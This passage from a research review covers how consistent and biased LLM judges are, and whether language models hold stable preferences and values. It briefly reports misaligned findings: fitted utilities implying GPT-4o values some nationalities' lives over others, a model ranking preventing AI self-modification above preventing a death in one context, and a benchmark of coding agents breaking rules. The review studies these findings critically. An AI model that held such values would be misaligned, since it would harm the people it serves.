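Choi and colleagues ran seven judges at temperature 0 on an original prompt and three lightly edited versions, with typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. They calculated prompt consistency and marginal reliability. Prompt consistency is a coefficient of variation that measures how much the link between ratings and estimated quality varies between versions of the prompt. Lower is better, and they accept values up to 0.10. Marginal reliability is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates. They accept values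 above 0.7.

A judge can do well on one statistic and poorly on the other. When the judges rated generated images, marginal reliability was high (0.80 to 0.96), but the prompt-consistency statistic was between 0.16 and 1.32. The judges therefore separated good images from bad ones under any one set of prompts, but small edits to the prompts changed how they used the scale. When they rated the understandability of chatbot replies, marginal reliability was only 0.34 to 0.53.

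Choi and colleagues also tested changes to the rubric. For ratings of how natural a reply sounds, more detailed instructions improved GPT-4o's prompt consistency from 0.28 to 0.10 (lower is better), and asking it to reason first improved the figure to 0.01. For GPT-4o-mini, however, adding reasoning to the detailed instructions worsened the figure from 0.21 to 0.47. Replacing the three-point naturalness scale with a five-point scale raised marginal reliability from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95. A finer scale provides more information per rating, so this increase does not necessarily mean the judges became more consistent.

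According to Choi and colleagues, a judge with low marginal reliability "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that restriction of range affects this statistic too, so even an accurate judge will score low on it if almost every chatbot reply is understandable. The framework also applies only to rating scales, not to pairwise verdicts. The study included no exact repeats, so it cannot show how much of the variation is sampling noise.

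### Why some judges are more consistent than others

Yagubyan's judges had ICCs of 0.58 and 0.77 for their separate scores. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report an ICC of 0.977 in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, a study of whether models trained to write insecure code also become harmful in unrelated ways. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate the models' sentence completions from 0 to 10. To test the judge, they had it score 100 completions three times at temperature 0, and 94 received the same score every time. The average standard deviation per completion was 0.09 points, which implies an average of about 1.5 points for the six whose scores changed.

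Much of the gap between these ICCs could come from how widely scores varied across the texts being judged. Schreiber and Goldstein chose about a third of their completions from each of the low, middle and high score ranges, while Yagubyan's answers nearly all scored around 9. If the completions' scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, an ICC of 0.977 would imply an error variance of about 0.2. The variance between answers in Yagubyan's study was only about 0.44, so a judge with the same error variance would have an ICC of 0.44/0.64, or about 0.69, which lies between the two values Yagubyan found. A high ICC is also weak evidence that another judge would give the same scores, and a second judge agreed with Haiku only moderately.

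Even within one study, the same judge changes its verdict more often when it rates the two answers as close. Yorke used one run to measure how strongly GPT-4.1 preferred one answer, then checked whether the outcome changed between two other runs. On a scale from 0 (a tie) to 2 (the strongest preference), the outcome changed for 43 percent of prompts at 0 and 34 percent at 0.5, but for only about 5 percent at 1.5 or above. Yorke's scoring rule caused a small part of this, because it counted a tie in one answer order and a slight preference in the other as a win. Treating those cases as ties reduced the overall share of outcomes that changed from 21.2 to 19.3 percent.

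Temperature affects some judges much more than others. Lau had five models score a company chatbot's answers ten times each for relevance, accuracy and completeness, at temperatures 0 and 1. At temperature 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes gave the same answer 0 in one run and 1, the maximum, in another, but its scores hardly varied at temperature 0. The two GPT models were also more consistent at temperature 0, but the two Claude models barely improved, and Claude Haiku 4.5's completeness scores varied slightly more. Lau's data are private and the study reports standard deviations without reliability coefficients, so its results are hard to compare with the ICCs above. The Claude results show that Schreiber and Goldstein's high ICC for Haiku does not carry over to every task.

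Asking a judge to reason before its verdict can make it less consistent. In Yorke's study, outcomes changed between identical runs for 18 to 21 percent of prompts when GPT-4.1 reasoned first, but for only 2 to 7 percent when it gave just a verdict. As with reasoning models, the longer text probably gives rounding differences more chances to change the verdict. But the verdict-only format also produced more ties, raising their share from 18.5 to 43.5 percent with the original criteria. The judge may therefore have been more consistent because it distinguished less between answers.

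Model judges repeat their scores more consistently when the criteria are clear. In Lau's study, completeness scores were the least stable, perhaps because a judge has to decide how much information a question requires. The rubric also told judges to give 0 to answers such as "I don't know", but an answer that explains why the information is unavailable is a borderline case. By contrast, *ListQA* (2026) uses factual questions whose answers are lists. When GPT-OSS-120B scored three models' answers five times at temperature 0.7, 86 to 90 percent of the 9,045 items received the same score every time.

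Changing the rubric can affect a judge's average results more than repeating the request does. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), Qwen3-32B's agreement with the correct judgments varied by at most 0.6 percentage points across three temperatures, but fell by 4.8 to 6.5 points when a one-sentence instruction replaced a structured rubric. The effect differed in size for another pair of models, and on hard questions it also differed in direction. The study treats the 0.6 points as an upper limit on variation between runs, but this limit can apply only to the average, not to individual verdicts.

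To measure how changing a rubric affects individual verdicts, researchers need to subtract the changes that occur when the same rubric is rerun. Yorke replaced Arena-Hard's criteria with a rubric that put accuracy first, and 26.9 percent of outcomes differed from those under the original. Rerunning each rubric changed 21.2 and 19.3 percent of outcomes, so only about 6.7 percentage points of the difference exceeded the variation between runs.

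## Judges that are consistently biased and judges that disagree

Suppose a judge compares two models' answers to 100 questions. Model X's answer comes first for 50 questions and model Y's for the other 50. The judge ignores the content and always picks the first answer.

| Run | Wins for X | Wins for Y | Agreement with first run | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 50 | 50 | | |
| Exact repeat | 50 | 50 | 100% | 1 |
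| Every pair in reverse order | 50 | 50 | 0% | −1 |

This judge would get a perfect score on exact repeats. Its totals would not look suspicious either, because two equally good models would also win about 50 comparisons each.

Exact repeats reveal random error between runs. A constant bias recurs in every run, so averaging more repeats only gives a more precise estimate of the biased score. To detect the bias, researchers have to vary the condition that produces it, such as the order of the answers, or compare the judge with another judge or a person.

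### Position bias

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested for position bias by showing judges each pair in both orders, and found that most of them favoured the first answer. Researchers now summarise such tests in two ways. The reversal rate is the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the answers swap places. The position bias score is the distance between the first answer's win rate and one half. If a judge picks the first answer in both orders for a share f of the pairs, and the second in both orders for a share s, then without ties

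reversal rate = f + s

position bias = |f − s| / 2

A judge with f and s both at 10 percent has a position bias of zero, although its verdict depends on the order for one pair in five.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured repeatability and order effects separately. Four models summarized 200 Guardian science articles at nearly equal length, and four judges compared the summaries. In identical passes over 50 of the articles, GPT-4o-mini changed 1.6 percent of its verdicts. When the summaries swapped places, it reversed its verdict on 45 to 47 percent of pairs.

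The favoured position was usually the one next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders for 52 percent of pairs and the second for 1 percent. When the article came last, it picked the first in both orders for 7 percent and the second for 26 percent. A researcher who tried only one layout could have misjudged which position DeepSeek favours in general.

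Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they cannot distinguish two summaries. The evidence is indirect. The pairs with reversed verdicts were hardly more similar than the rest, but nearly all the pairs were close paraphrases, and the study has no human ratings of their quality.

The direction of the bias can also depend on the question. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model picked the same winner in 98.6 percent of 493 identical requests. Swapping the order of the statements changed 8.8 percent of verdicts in one study and 8.5 percent in another. The model tended to favor the second statement in the first study but showed almost no preference for either position in the other.

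### Norman and colleagues' 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026. They used three benchmarks: 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench with expert human verdicts, 350 pairs from JudgeBench in which one answer is objectively correct, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They ran all judges at temperature 0 and turned off or limited reasoning in models that normally reason before answering. For 17 judges, they repeated the comparisons on the first two benchmarks three to five times and also swapped the order of the answers.

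| Judge | MT-Bench repeat reliability | MT-Bench reversal rate | MT-Bench position bias | JudgeBench repeat reliability | JudgeBench reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.192 | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.125 | 0.915 | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.038 | 0.978 | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 0.047 | 0.896 | 38.0% |
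| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.004 | 0.974 | 2.2% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.020 | 0.878 | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had repeat reliability above 0.95 but position bias above 0.10, a combination Norman and colleagues call the consistency–bias paradox. Qwen had the highest repeat reliability and the largest position bias in the study. But consistency does not cause bias, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on both measures.

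The repeat figures that Norman and colleagues describe as Krippendorff's alpha appear to be plain percentage agreement. When three runs split between two verdicts, they always split two to one, so the rate at which two runs disagree is twice the share of minority verdicts. For Claude Opus 4.6 on MT-Bench, that share was 2.1 percent, which implies 95.8 percent agreement, exactly the figure reported. If the two verdicts were equally common, the corresponding alpha would be about 0.92.

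If the figures are percentage agreement, they provide a baseline for the reversal rates. Two identical runs of Opus disagreed on 4.2 percent of MT-Bench pairs, slightly more than the 3.8 percent that changed after a swap, so Opus shows no sign of a position effect. Qwen's verdicts changed on 0.8 percent of pairs without a swap and 18.9 percent with one. Minimax had a position bias near zero but a reversal rate of 18.1 percent. Random variation could explain about 11 points of that, and the remaining reversals must have favored the first and second positions about equally.

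Qwen's position bias of 0.192 is about twice the maximum that the formula above gives for its reversal rate. Ties may explain the excess, because a tie counts as a win for neither position and can move the first answer's win rate away from one half. The reversal rates are better evidence and support the same conclusion about Qwen.

The judges' rankings by agreement with the reference labels depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The judges' kappas were closer together on MT-Bench (0.38 to 0.51) than on JudgeBench (0.27 to 0.88), so small differences on MT-Bench could move a judge several places.

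The study found almost no preference for longer answers, with correlations between length and verdict below 0.011 for every judge. This result may not extend to other tasks. The longer summary won 74 percent of comparisons before Zarei and colleagues equalised the lengths, though longer summaries may also have covered more of the article.

### Correcting for chance

On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human verdict in 79 to 85 percent of comparisons, but their kappas were 34 to 41 points lower. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible verdicts. For a judge with 85 percent agreement, that gives

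κ = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78

The reported kappas are closer to 0.48, which would require chance agreement of 71 percent. Ties are a more likely explanation for most of the gap. The percentages exclude comparisons that the human raters called ties, while the kappas apparently include them, so picking a winner in those cases lowers only a judge's kappa.

RewardBench is simpler because it has two labels, which the researchers made about equally common. Chance agreement is then one half, so kappa is twice the percentage agreement minus 1, and it falls below percentage agreement by the judge's error rate. GPT-5.4 agreed with 94.0 percent of the labels, which implies a kappa of 0.88, the same as the reported value.

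The researchers had to randomise the order of the answers to get this result. RewardBench's standard setup always puts the preferred answer first, so the judge in the opening example would score 100 percent. Calculating kappa would not reveal the problem, because observed agreement equals chance agreement when the answer key contains only one label.

A common objection to kappa is that it falls when one label dominates, even if the judge is no worse. Suppose a safety judge catches 90 percent of harmful replies and correctly passes 95 percent of harmless ones. Its kappa with the correct labels is 0.85 if half the replies are harmful, but 0.40 if only 2 percent are. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for rule-breaking by coding agents, cites this effect to explain why Gemini 3 Flash's kappa with human labels was 0.85 for one kind of violation but slightly below zero for two rare kinds.

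*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a different coefficient, AC1, when one label covers more than about 60 percent of cases. AC1 assumes that chance agreement is low when one label dominates, so it can overstate agreement. If two judges each flag 10 of 1,000 replies as harmful but never flag the same one, they agree on 98 percent of replies. Their AC1 is 0.98 because they agree that most replies are harmless, but their kappa is −0.01 because they never agree on a harmful one.

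*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that chance correction is irrelevant when the correct labels are known. It recommends averaging the judge's success rates on the two classes. The safety judge scores 92.5 percent on this measure, no matter how rare harmful replies are.

### Disagreement between judges

Exact repeats also cannot show whether another judge would reach the same verdict. The two judges that Yagubyan ran 50 times per question had the same majority preference on only 22 of 29 questions (kappa 0.51). Zarei and colleagues found kappas of 0.29 to 0.52 between pairs of judges, even after combining each judge's verdicts from both orders. Their four judges still ranked the summarising models similarly, so the choice of judge affected individual verdicts more than the overall ranking.

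Judges that give scores can also differ in severity, or how harshly they mark. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school examination three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The study was preregistered, meaning that Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses before collecting data, although the evidence for the timing is Sunkavalli's own records.

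On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. Their correlations with the human marks were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. At a pass mark of 600, 56 percent of all the essays would have passed on the human marks but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite.

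Differences in how severe the judges were made up 16.7 percent of the variance in the scores, and differences in how they ranked particular essays made up another 14.3 percent. Variation between repeats made up 7.8 percent, and it is the only part that more repeats would reduce. Lowering the temperature to 0 changed no judge's average by more than 9 points.

The Brazilian marks came from websites that do not identify their raters, so they are an uncertain standard, but the 219-point spread between judges does not depend on them. Sunkavalli also used 1,400 English essays that two trained people had marked. The two people's average scores differed by at most 1 percent of the scale, while the averages of 11 model judges spanned 15 to 33 percent. Eleven judges will naturally span a wider range than two people, but the judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times the one implied by the human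 pair. Severity also depends partly on the prompt. Rewording the English marking instructions considerably changed the order of the judges from harshest to most lenient, though rewording the Portuguese ones changed it little.

Newer versions of a judge marked differently from older ones. Average scores fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. The smallest of the five changes studied, a fall of 19 points from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, was still larger than random variation would produce. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years could mistake the lower scores for a sharp decline in its students' writing. Agreement with the human marks also clearly changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that only severity would shift.

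A judge that gives several marks to one essay may also show a halo effect, in which its overall impression influences every mark. Repeating the marking can miss this because the judge may form the same impression each time. Sunkavalli's preregistered comparison suggested that models showed at least as much halo as trained people, but it compared models' marks on Portuguese essays with people's marks on English ones. When Sunkavalli compared both on the same English essays, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two people. Sunkavalli ran this check only after seeing the first result and considers the question unresolved.

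### Agreement on rank but not on level

Comparing the consistency and absolute-agreement versions of the ICC separates disagreement about how items rank from disagreement about how high to score them. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) used both versions to compare four model judges with three people trained in psychiatry. Both groups rated replies to 1,000 requests for mental health support on seven qualities, each on a scale of 1 to 5.

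| Judge and quality | Experts' mean | Judge's mean | Consistency ICC | Absolute-agreement ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, empathy | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| o4-mini, informativeness | 3.96 | 3.82 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| o4-mini, safety | 4.72 | 4.97 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

GPT-4o ranked the models' empathy much as the experts did, but scored it 0.8 points higher on average. The two coefficients imply that this difference accounted for about two thirds of the total variance. Someone choosing the most empathetic model could use GPT-4o's ranking, but a minimum empathy score of 4 would generally be easier to reach with GPT-4o as the judge than with the experts.

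On safety, o4-mini agreed poorly with the experts about both the order of the models and the level of the scores. Restriction of range may be part of the reason, since the experts' average safety scores for the nine models all lay between 4.46 and 4.96. The ICCs are also imprecise because they rest on only nine model averages per judge. For example, the 95 percent interval for GPT-4o's consistency on empathy ran from 0.33 to 0.89. The ICCs don't show how well a judge would agree with an expert about a single reply.

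### Transitivity

A judge can contradict itself even if it sees each pair only once. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C, a property called transitivity. If it prefers C to A instead, the three verdicts form a cycle, and no ranking fits them all. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a judge that chose at random would produce cycles in 25 percent of triples.

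In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, listed in the ICML 2026 programme, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested four judges on eight summaries of each of 30 documents. A judge's preferences among three summaries form a cycle if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Depending on the judge and the quality it was assessing, only 0.8 to 4.1 percent of triples formed cycles, but 33 to 67 percent of documents had at least one.

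Both figures can be true because eight summaries form 56 triples. If cycles occurred independently at a rate of 0.8 percent, 36 percent of documents would contain at least one (1 − 0.992⁵⁶), close to the 33 percent observed at that rate. At 4.1 percent, the same calculation gives 90 percent, but the observed share was 50 percent because the cycles were concentrated in fewer documents. In the worst case, 30 percent of one document's triples were cycles, more than random choice would produce on average. The share of documents with a cycle depends heavily on how many summaries the judge compares, and with three per document it would equal the overall cycle rate.

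Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the rankings by overriding as few verdicts as possible, but the repaired rankings were not consistently closer to human rankings. Some of the cycles may have come from near-ties, since the judges had to pick a winner every time, or from position bias, since the study does not describe swapping the order of the summaries.

Zarei and colleagues looked for cycles only in triples where a judge had picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. At most 1.7 percent of these triples were cycles, and four of the eight combinations of judge and layout had none. But only 15 to 46 percent of triples met the condition, and they were probably the easier ones to judge.

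Transitive verdicts can still be worthless. If the summaries always appear in the same order, a judge that always picks the first of each pair never produces a cycle, because the earlier summary wins every comparison.

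## Stated preferences and values

Preferences, like opinions, have no correct answers, so researchers can only test whether a model's choices agree with one another. In this literature, a preference is a tendency to choose one option over another, and the word does not imply that the model wants anything. Each test below is generally harder to pass than the one before.

| Test | What a stable preference requires |
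|---|---|
| Exact repeat | The model chooses the same option nearly every time |
| Swapped order | It chooses the same option when the two trade places |
| Rewording | It chooses the same option when the wording, labels or language change |
| New context | It chooses the same option when the choice is part of a different task |
| One ranking | Its choices among many options fit a single order from best to worst |

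A model could pass the first four tests on every pair and still fail the last if its choices formed cycles, as some judges' verdicts do.

### Random utility models

Choices vary between repeats, so researchers who look for a single ranking usually fit a random utility model. It gives each option a utility, a number for how attractive the option is, which fluctuates around an average. In each trial, the option with the higher utility at that moment wins. In the version named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, utilities are independent and normally distributed, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

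P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose a horse has a mean utility of 1.0 and a variance of 0.64, and a kayak has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.36. The means differ by 0.6 and the square root of the summed variances is 1, so the language model chooses the horse with probability Φ(0.6), or 73 percent. It chooses the kayak in the other 27 percent of repeats, which is consistent with a stable preference for the horse. The Bradley–Terry model, a common alternative, replaces Φ with a logistic curve.

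Researchers find the means and variances that best match the observed choices, then test whether these predict choices between pairs they left out.

### The argument for coherent values

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this method to argue that language models have coherent values. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments, they ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1, with the outcomes in both orders.

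In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples of options formed preference cycles, compared with the 25 percent that random choice would produce. A Thurstone model also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across seven languages and across changes in phrasing, spelling and option labels. Some of the fitted values were disturbing, such as those implying that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

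Order effects seem to contradict this picture, but Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a model that always answers "A" is expressing indifference when the prompt does not allow it to say so. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever came first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns the constant "A" answers into a 50–50 split, which markedly improved the fitted models' predictions.

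The car example supports this reading, because the order effect appears where the two options are close in value. The better predictions are weaker evidence, because averaging produces a 50–50 split whenever position decides the answer, whether the model is indifferent, cannot compare the options or favours a letter. If the model were truly indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should prefer $3,100 to the car. A model that kept answering "A" over a wide range of sums would more likely be unable to compare the two.

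Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose "No preference" between lives in different countries once that option was available. This also suggests that forced choices can hide indifference, but it casts doubt on the exchange rate between American and Japanese lives too.

The full argument has four premises:

1. Forced choices between described outcomes reveal preferences.
2. Answers that follow position express indifference.
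3. The remaining inconsistencies are noise around one ranking.
4. The ranking holds beyond the prompts tested.

Order effects between options that a model otherwise ranks far apart would count against the second premise. Preference cycles too common to be noise would count against the third, and rankings that change with the task would count against the fourth. The claim that utilities guide behaviour needs further evidence. Mazeika and colleagues provide some by asking models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

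The low rate of cycles is limited evidence of stable preferences, because the rate depends on how far apart the outcomes are. If a model picks the better outcome of every pair 99 percent of the time, only about 1 percent of triples will form cycles (0.99² × 0.01 + 0.01² × 0.99). The list includes both kayaks and asteroid impacts, so many pairs are that easy. A wide range of outcomes makes a ranking look stable even if the model orders similar outcomes erratically, which is the reverse of restriction of range.

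### Cycles beyond sampling noise

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested the third premise on seven open models. The models compared pairs of items from four sets of 50: jokes by how funny they were, people by which one a self-driving car should sacrifice, US cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders under four versions of the prompt, with repeats.

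The test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then A should beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates:

P(A over C) ≥ max(P(A over B), P(B over C))

Chawla and colleagues measured the average shortfall from this condition and compared it with the shortfall in simulated choices that depended only on the gap between two items' scores. They did this separately for each combination of prompt and order, so differences in prompt or order could not cause the result. The shortfall exceeded sampling noise every time. The median excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

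Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with independent noise can explain these choices. This goes too far as a reply to Mazeika and colleagues, because a Thurstone model that gives each option its own variance can violate the condition. Suppose options A, B and C have mean utilities of 1.2, 1.0 and 0, and standard deviations of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. Then A beats B 54 percent of the time and B beats C 92 percent, but A beats C only 72 percent.

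A Thurstone model cannot produce a cycle of majorities, because the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues describe one such cycle in data combining all prompts and orders. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. Cycles like this count against Mazeika and colleagues' model if they are too common to be due to chance.

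Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several internally consistent rankings. A model that uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each in two thirds of trials. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings. In most cases the mixture predicted unseen choices at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on half-lives and the car dilemmas.

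Several rankings do not necessarily reflect several sets of values, since they also appeared in the factual tasks. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Multiple rankings also do not explain all the intransitivity. The mixture model found only one ranking in Gemma 4 31B's answers to the car dilemmas, yet those answers still broke the condition more often than would be expected from noise.

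### Prices and small improvements

If a model's answers come from a single utility function, different questions about the same options should give compatible numbers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six models, with flights, apartments and hotel rooms as the options. The models estimated what a person described in the prompt would pay, so the results concern the models' judgments of someone else's preferences, not the models' own values.

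Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for an item. Others presented two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive. Suppose a model says that the person would pay up to $200 for one room and $260 for another, and the rooms cost $180 and $220. The first room is worth $20 more than its price and the second $40 more, so the second price would have to rise by $20. If the model instead says that the second price must fall by $10, that answer implies that the person prefers the first offer, while the valuations imply that the person prefers the second.

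Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times in fresh conversations and compared the averages. They grouped the questions by the kind of item and the person described, which gave nine groups per model. For five of the models, no single set of values fitted any group. For Qwen 3.6 27B, they could rule out a single set in four of the nine groups.

The two kinds of question gave detectably different values in 41.7 to 87.5 percent of comparisons, depending on the model, and the answers clearly favoured opposite offers in 2.1 to 12.5 percent. Qwen had the lowest rate of detectable differences but the worst fit for hotels, with a typical error of 45 percent of the average price. Its low rate probably reflects noisier answers, which make differences harder to detect. For flights and apartments, no model's typical error exceeded 6.1 percent.

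The study has no human comparison. Ford and colleagues cite research finding that people rarely violate transitivity badly after accounting for response noise. But that research concerns the order of people's preferences, not the prices they state, which are known to depend on how a question is framed.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' choices respond consistently to small improvements in an outcome. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. Sixteen model configurations then compared each of the seven versions, including the original, with 30 unrelated outcomes, choosing 20 times per pair. Against any one unrelated outcome, a model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one.

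On average, only 59.5 percent of these seven-step sequences never fell. The figure ranged from 10.1 percent for a GLM-4.5 model without chat training to 80.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3 percent of the time, so a failure to recognise the improvements cannot explain most of the reversals.

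This test is strict because a sequence fails if it dips at any of its six steps. If each step had an independent 8 percent chance of a dip, 61 percent of sequences would pass, close to the observed average. Ajayi and colleagues also acknowledge that some neighbouring versions may be too similar for a model to tell apart.

However, a sequence can pass even when the model's choices don't respond to the improvements. If a model prefers the rival to all seven versions, the sequence is flat and passes because it never falls. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but the lowest share of sequences with a statistically clear trend, at 58 percent. Its pass rate may be high partly because some rivals were much better or worse than every version.

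The results do not support the claim that coherence grows with scale. Without reasoning, the pass rate was 25.3 percent for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1 percent for the larger Mini and 41.3 percent for the full model. Reasoning raised all three rates by 17 to 33 percentage points, but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's rate from 79.5 to 70.7 percent.

### When the task changes the preference

Mazeika and colleagues also placed programming material unrelated to the choice before their questions and found that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead made the choice part of a writing task. Five models chose between options for a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog, or with no task.

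In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six qualities, including "better vibes" and higher life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task produced a statistically significant difference in 37 percent of tests, compared with 10 percent for paraphrasing and 5 percent for changing the temperature. At the 5 percent significance level, about 5 percent of tests would show a difference by chance alone, so temperature had no clear effect. These percentages measure how often a change was detectable, not how large it was.

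The second experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes in each context. On average, 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, although the rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96. The correlation can stay high despite these changes because the list runs from nuclear war to curing Alzheimer's disease, and no context changes the order of those two. Among outcomes about human lives, the correlation between the two least similar contexts averaged only 0.71.

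Exchange rates between outcomes varied more. Trhlik and colleagues calculated them in each context by dividing one outcome's utility by another's, with the utility of "no change" set to zero. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. These ratios become unstable when the second utility is near zero, which may explain why 5 percent of Mistral Small 4's ratios varied more than 155-fold.

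Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates differently, but their method also magnifies small changes. They fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

If two countries have the same a, then N₁ lives in the first are worth N₂ in the second when

N₁ / N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a)

With a = 0.25, a change of only 0.25 in b₂ − b₁ multiplies the exchange rate by 2.7.

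Some changes in ranking matter for safety. In the school essay context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given region for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video blog context and for none in the other three contexts.

### Unreliable or conditional?

Suppose a model picks Kenya over Canada in 90 percent of repeats when it writes a video blog and in 10 percent when it writes a school essay. Its choices are consistent within each context, but pooling the two gives 50 percent, which looks like indifference.

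As in Kishore's analysis of wordings, what counts as error depends on the claim being tested. Differences between contexts are evidence against a claim about what the model prefers in general, but not against a claim limited to school essays. To tell a conditional preference from an erratic one, researchers also need to repeat identical prompts within each context as a baseline.

The country rankings that Trhlik and colleagues found seem to depend largely on context. Compared with their average rankings across contexts, all five models ranked Global South countries higher for the video blog and Global North countries higher when there was no task. Asking without a task therefore also affects the rankings, so it can't serve as a neutral baseline.

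A preference can reasonably depend on context, as when someone prefers soup in winter and salad in summer. A model may similarly choose a country to suit a video blog's audience, and the study does not distinguish a change in the model's preference from a change in what it infers the user wants. But a conditional preference can also be a bad one, since writing a school essay is no obvious reason to rank preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death. A safety evaluation that measures preferences in only one context could miss such a reversal.

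### Preferences as incentives

A person who wants an outcome will usually work harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven language models also work harder for outcomes with higher fitted utilities. They first had the models choose between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. They then estimated the utilities by fitting a Thurstone model to these choices. It predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 percent for every combination of language model and kind of outcome.

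The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt presented the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each pair, the model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked in its top third and the other for an outcome in its bottom third. Three model judges compared the entries in both orders without seeing the promised outcomes.

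Zhou and Ackerman varied other parts of the prompt in the same way to check that quality could change and that the judges would detect the difference. The win rates below exclude ties.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Win rate of first | Clear improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 model-task pairs |
| Urges the model to do its best | Does not | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
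| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | Quality fell on average |

The 95 percent interval for the first result is 48.7 to 53.6 percent, so any effect is small. Poorly estimated utilities probably do not explain this, because they predicted other choices well. The models could also have done better, since direct encouragement produced entries that easily beat their ordinary ones, while entries written for a high-utility outcome were no better than ordinary. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing essays helped.

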